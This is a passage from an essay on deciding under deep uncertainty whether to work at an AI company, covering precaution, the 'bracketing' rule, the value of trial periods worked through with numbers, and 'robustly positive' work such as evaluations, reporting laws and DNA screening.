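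Precaution is more useful for choosing between tasks than between careers. An engineer who publishes a cheaper way to train powerful models can't take it back, whereas work on protecting models from theft is much easier to undo. Precaution therefore supports refusing to publish or share some discoveries, but it can permit either taking or declining a job that consists mostly of reversible work.

### Setting aside what nobody can assess

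Kollin and colleagues propose that people set aside the effects they are clueless about and decide based on the rest, a rule they call bracketing. They illustrate it with Andreas Mogensen's choice between two charities. In their invented numbers, a donation for bed nets does 10 units of good for a child at risk of malaria, while a donation that grants a critically ill child's wish does 1. Future generations gain 50 units if natural resources last and lose 100 if those resources run out. The chance of resources running out is 30 per cent if the donor pays for the wish, but could be anything from 30 to 80 per cent if the donor pays for bed nets, because the effects of population growth are so unclear.

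The wish then has an expected value of 6, while the value of the nets ranges from −60 to +15, so the range rule permits both. Bracketing leaves out future generations, because it is unclear which donation is better for them. Without them, the nets are worth 10 units and the wish is worth 1, so the donor should pay for the nets.

In the simplest version, the decision-maker considers each person separately and ignores everyone for whom the better option is unclear. This can lead to choosing a much worse option. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit of benefit and gives 10 to either Ben or Cal, while option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever man A would have left out. Nobody knows which man that is. B is certain to do more good, by 20 units to 11. But because it is unclear which option is better for Ben or for Cal, the decision-maker ignores both men and chooses A for Ann's sake.

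In the version that Kollin and colleagues prefer, we look for the largest groups of people for whom one option is clearly better. In this example that group is all three people, so the version gives the right answer, B. But even this version can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, because each comparison leaves out different people. Someone who followed it one step at a time might pay to swap options and end up with a worse version of what they started with. Kollin and colleagues suggest a way of planning ahead that avoids this.

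Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours helping people soon over trying to improve the far future. Greaves and MacAskill argued in 2021 that uncertainty is unlikely to defeat the case for work on long-term risks. They doubted, for example, that anyone could reasonably think efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues call this overconfident, since such efforts can backfire and nobody has thought of every way the future could go.

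A reader of *Bracketing Cluelessness* objected that AI might soon kill many of the people who receive bed nets, so AI's effects can't simply be treated as far-off. If the engineer were clueless about those effects, bracketing could lead her to a strange conclusion. Her work might change each person's chance of dying by a few in a million, in an unknown direction, which would hardly matter to a child whose life her donations would save. She could therefore be confident that she would benefit the people she helps directly, while remaining clueless about her effect on everyone else. By bracketing, she might then decide to take whichever job pays more and donate the extra, ignoring the effect on extinction that made her hesitate.

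The advice also depends on how she divides up the effects. Kollin and colleagues use people as the units but say that short periods of someone's life, or regions of space and time, might work better. She would need a good reason for her choice of unit, because it could change which job she should take.

### Learning by trying

An engineer who can leave a job doesn't have to decide about all five years at once. If there are even odds that the job does 1 unit of good or 1.2 units of harm each year, committing for five years is worth

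0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 6 = −0.5.

If she tries it for a year, finds out whether it helps, and leaves if it doesn't, the value is

0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1.2 = +1.9.

A job that isn't worth committing to can therefore be well worth trying. But suppose her salary and colleagues would make it hard to quit, so that she would leave a harmful job only 30 per cent of the time. The expected harm in the bad case then rises from 1.2 to 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.56 units, and the value of trying the job falls to about +0.2. If she were less than 21 per cent likely to leave a harmful job, she shouldn't try it.

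Being able to leave is even more useful when she doesn't know the odds:

| Chance that the job helps | Commit for five years | Try it and leave if it does harm | Try it but leave only 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −2.7 | +0.7 | −1.7 |
| 50% | −0.5 | +1.9 | +0.2 |
| 70% | +1.7 | +3.1 | +2.1 |

If she is certain to leave the job if it turns out to be harmful, trying it is better than declining it for every probability in the range. She doesn't need to know the exact odds, only that the chance that the job helps is above about 19 per cent. If she would probably stay even in a harmful job, the value of trying it again runs from negative to positive, and the range rule permits her to either try it or decline it.

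Trying the job also fails if leaving doesn't stop the harm. Suppose that in her first year she invents a cheaper way to train models, and the company keeps using it after she leaves. If the method causes all 6 units of harm, trying the job is worth −0.5, the same as committing to it.

If she learns nothing during the year, she has no better reason to stay or leave than when she started. Leaving after a year is worth −0.1 and staying for all five is worth −0.5, so she should have declined. But she doesn't need perfect information for trying to be worthwhile. If she judged correctly 70 per cent of the time after the year, trying would still be worth about +0.6, and at even odds she only needs to be right more than 57 per cent of the time.

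In a trial year at an AI company, a developer could learn whether managers act on safety warnings and whether the company uses her research mainly to make models more capable. She probably couldn't learn whether speeding up AI development makes extinction more likely, because the clearest evidence would come too late. A trial year is therefore much more useful for resolving doubts about the company or her role than doubts about acceleration.

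She could find out some of this before she starts, for example by asking people who have left the team. If they could tell her for certain whether the job would help, she could avoid even the first harmful year, and the opportunity would be worth +2.5 instead of +1.9. A good decision rule should recommend asking them. Kollin and colleagues admit that their version of bracketing for a series of choices may not always recommend gathering information, even when doing so seems clearly right.

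### Looking for work that is good on most views

An engineer could also look for work that seems good whether dangerous AI is near or far off, and whether it is easy or hard to control. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends "robustly positive actions", including research on existential risk, AI governance and safety, and differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

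It can be hard to tell whether a technology is protective or dangerous. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points out that Bostrom's 2002 paper, which introduced the term "differential technological development", recommended developing superintelligence early because it could reduce other risks. A missile shield might tempt the country behind it to strike first, even though it looks defensive. Nielsen has heard some well-informed people say that brain implants are obviously protective, because they would help people keep up with AI, and others say that they are obviously dangerous. Fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft are much clearer cases because their effects are immediate and familiar.

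Byrnes argued in his discussion with MichaelStJules that some safety research is good on some plausible views and harmless on all of them, such as studying what would happen if a cosmic ray changed a single bit in an AI system's memory. He thought most technical safety work was like this, and took MichaelStJules to think almost none of it was. Even the cosmic ray research isn't completely safe, because published research can draw attention away from other problems. But requiring an option to be harmless on every conceivable view would rule out every option, as demanding certainty would.

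Several kinds of work outside the AI companies would be useful in most scenarios. Independent tests of dangerous abilities could show that a model isn't safe to release if advanced AI is close, and researchers can improve the tests in the meantime if it is far off. The tests could backfire if a company treats a passed test as proof of safety, so testers need to publish what their methods might miss. Laws that require companies to report accidents and protect whistleblowers would give people better information, whether they later decide to speed up AI development or slow it down. Such laws could still do harm if they exposed security weaknesses or created paperwork that replaced real precautions.

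There is a particularly strong case for screening orders for synthetic DNA, because it would make biological attacks harder even if AI turned out to be much less dangerous than people fear. But it would do little against an AI that took control by other means. An option can therefore look good on most views and still do little about the danger that worries someone most.

Because Muehlhauser had doubts about AI projects, he did almost entirely what he called "meta" work, such as building knowledge and training people. This keeps more options open than betting on one policy, but a programme that trains safety researchers may also supply AI companies with engineers who make models stronger. Nielsen recommends that people with different perspectives regularly and independently re-evaluate whether a line of work is protective. A funder could apply this by checking where a programme's graduates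 work five years later.

MichaelStJules was also looking for combinations of projects that hedge against each other. This is easier for a funder than for someone with one career, but an engineer could still hedge by donating part of her salary. The donation would have to do good if her job does harm. If she fears that her work brings dangerous AI closer, funding more research that also makes models more useful could add to the problem, whereas donating to a campaign for a coordinated pause could offset some of that harm.
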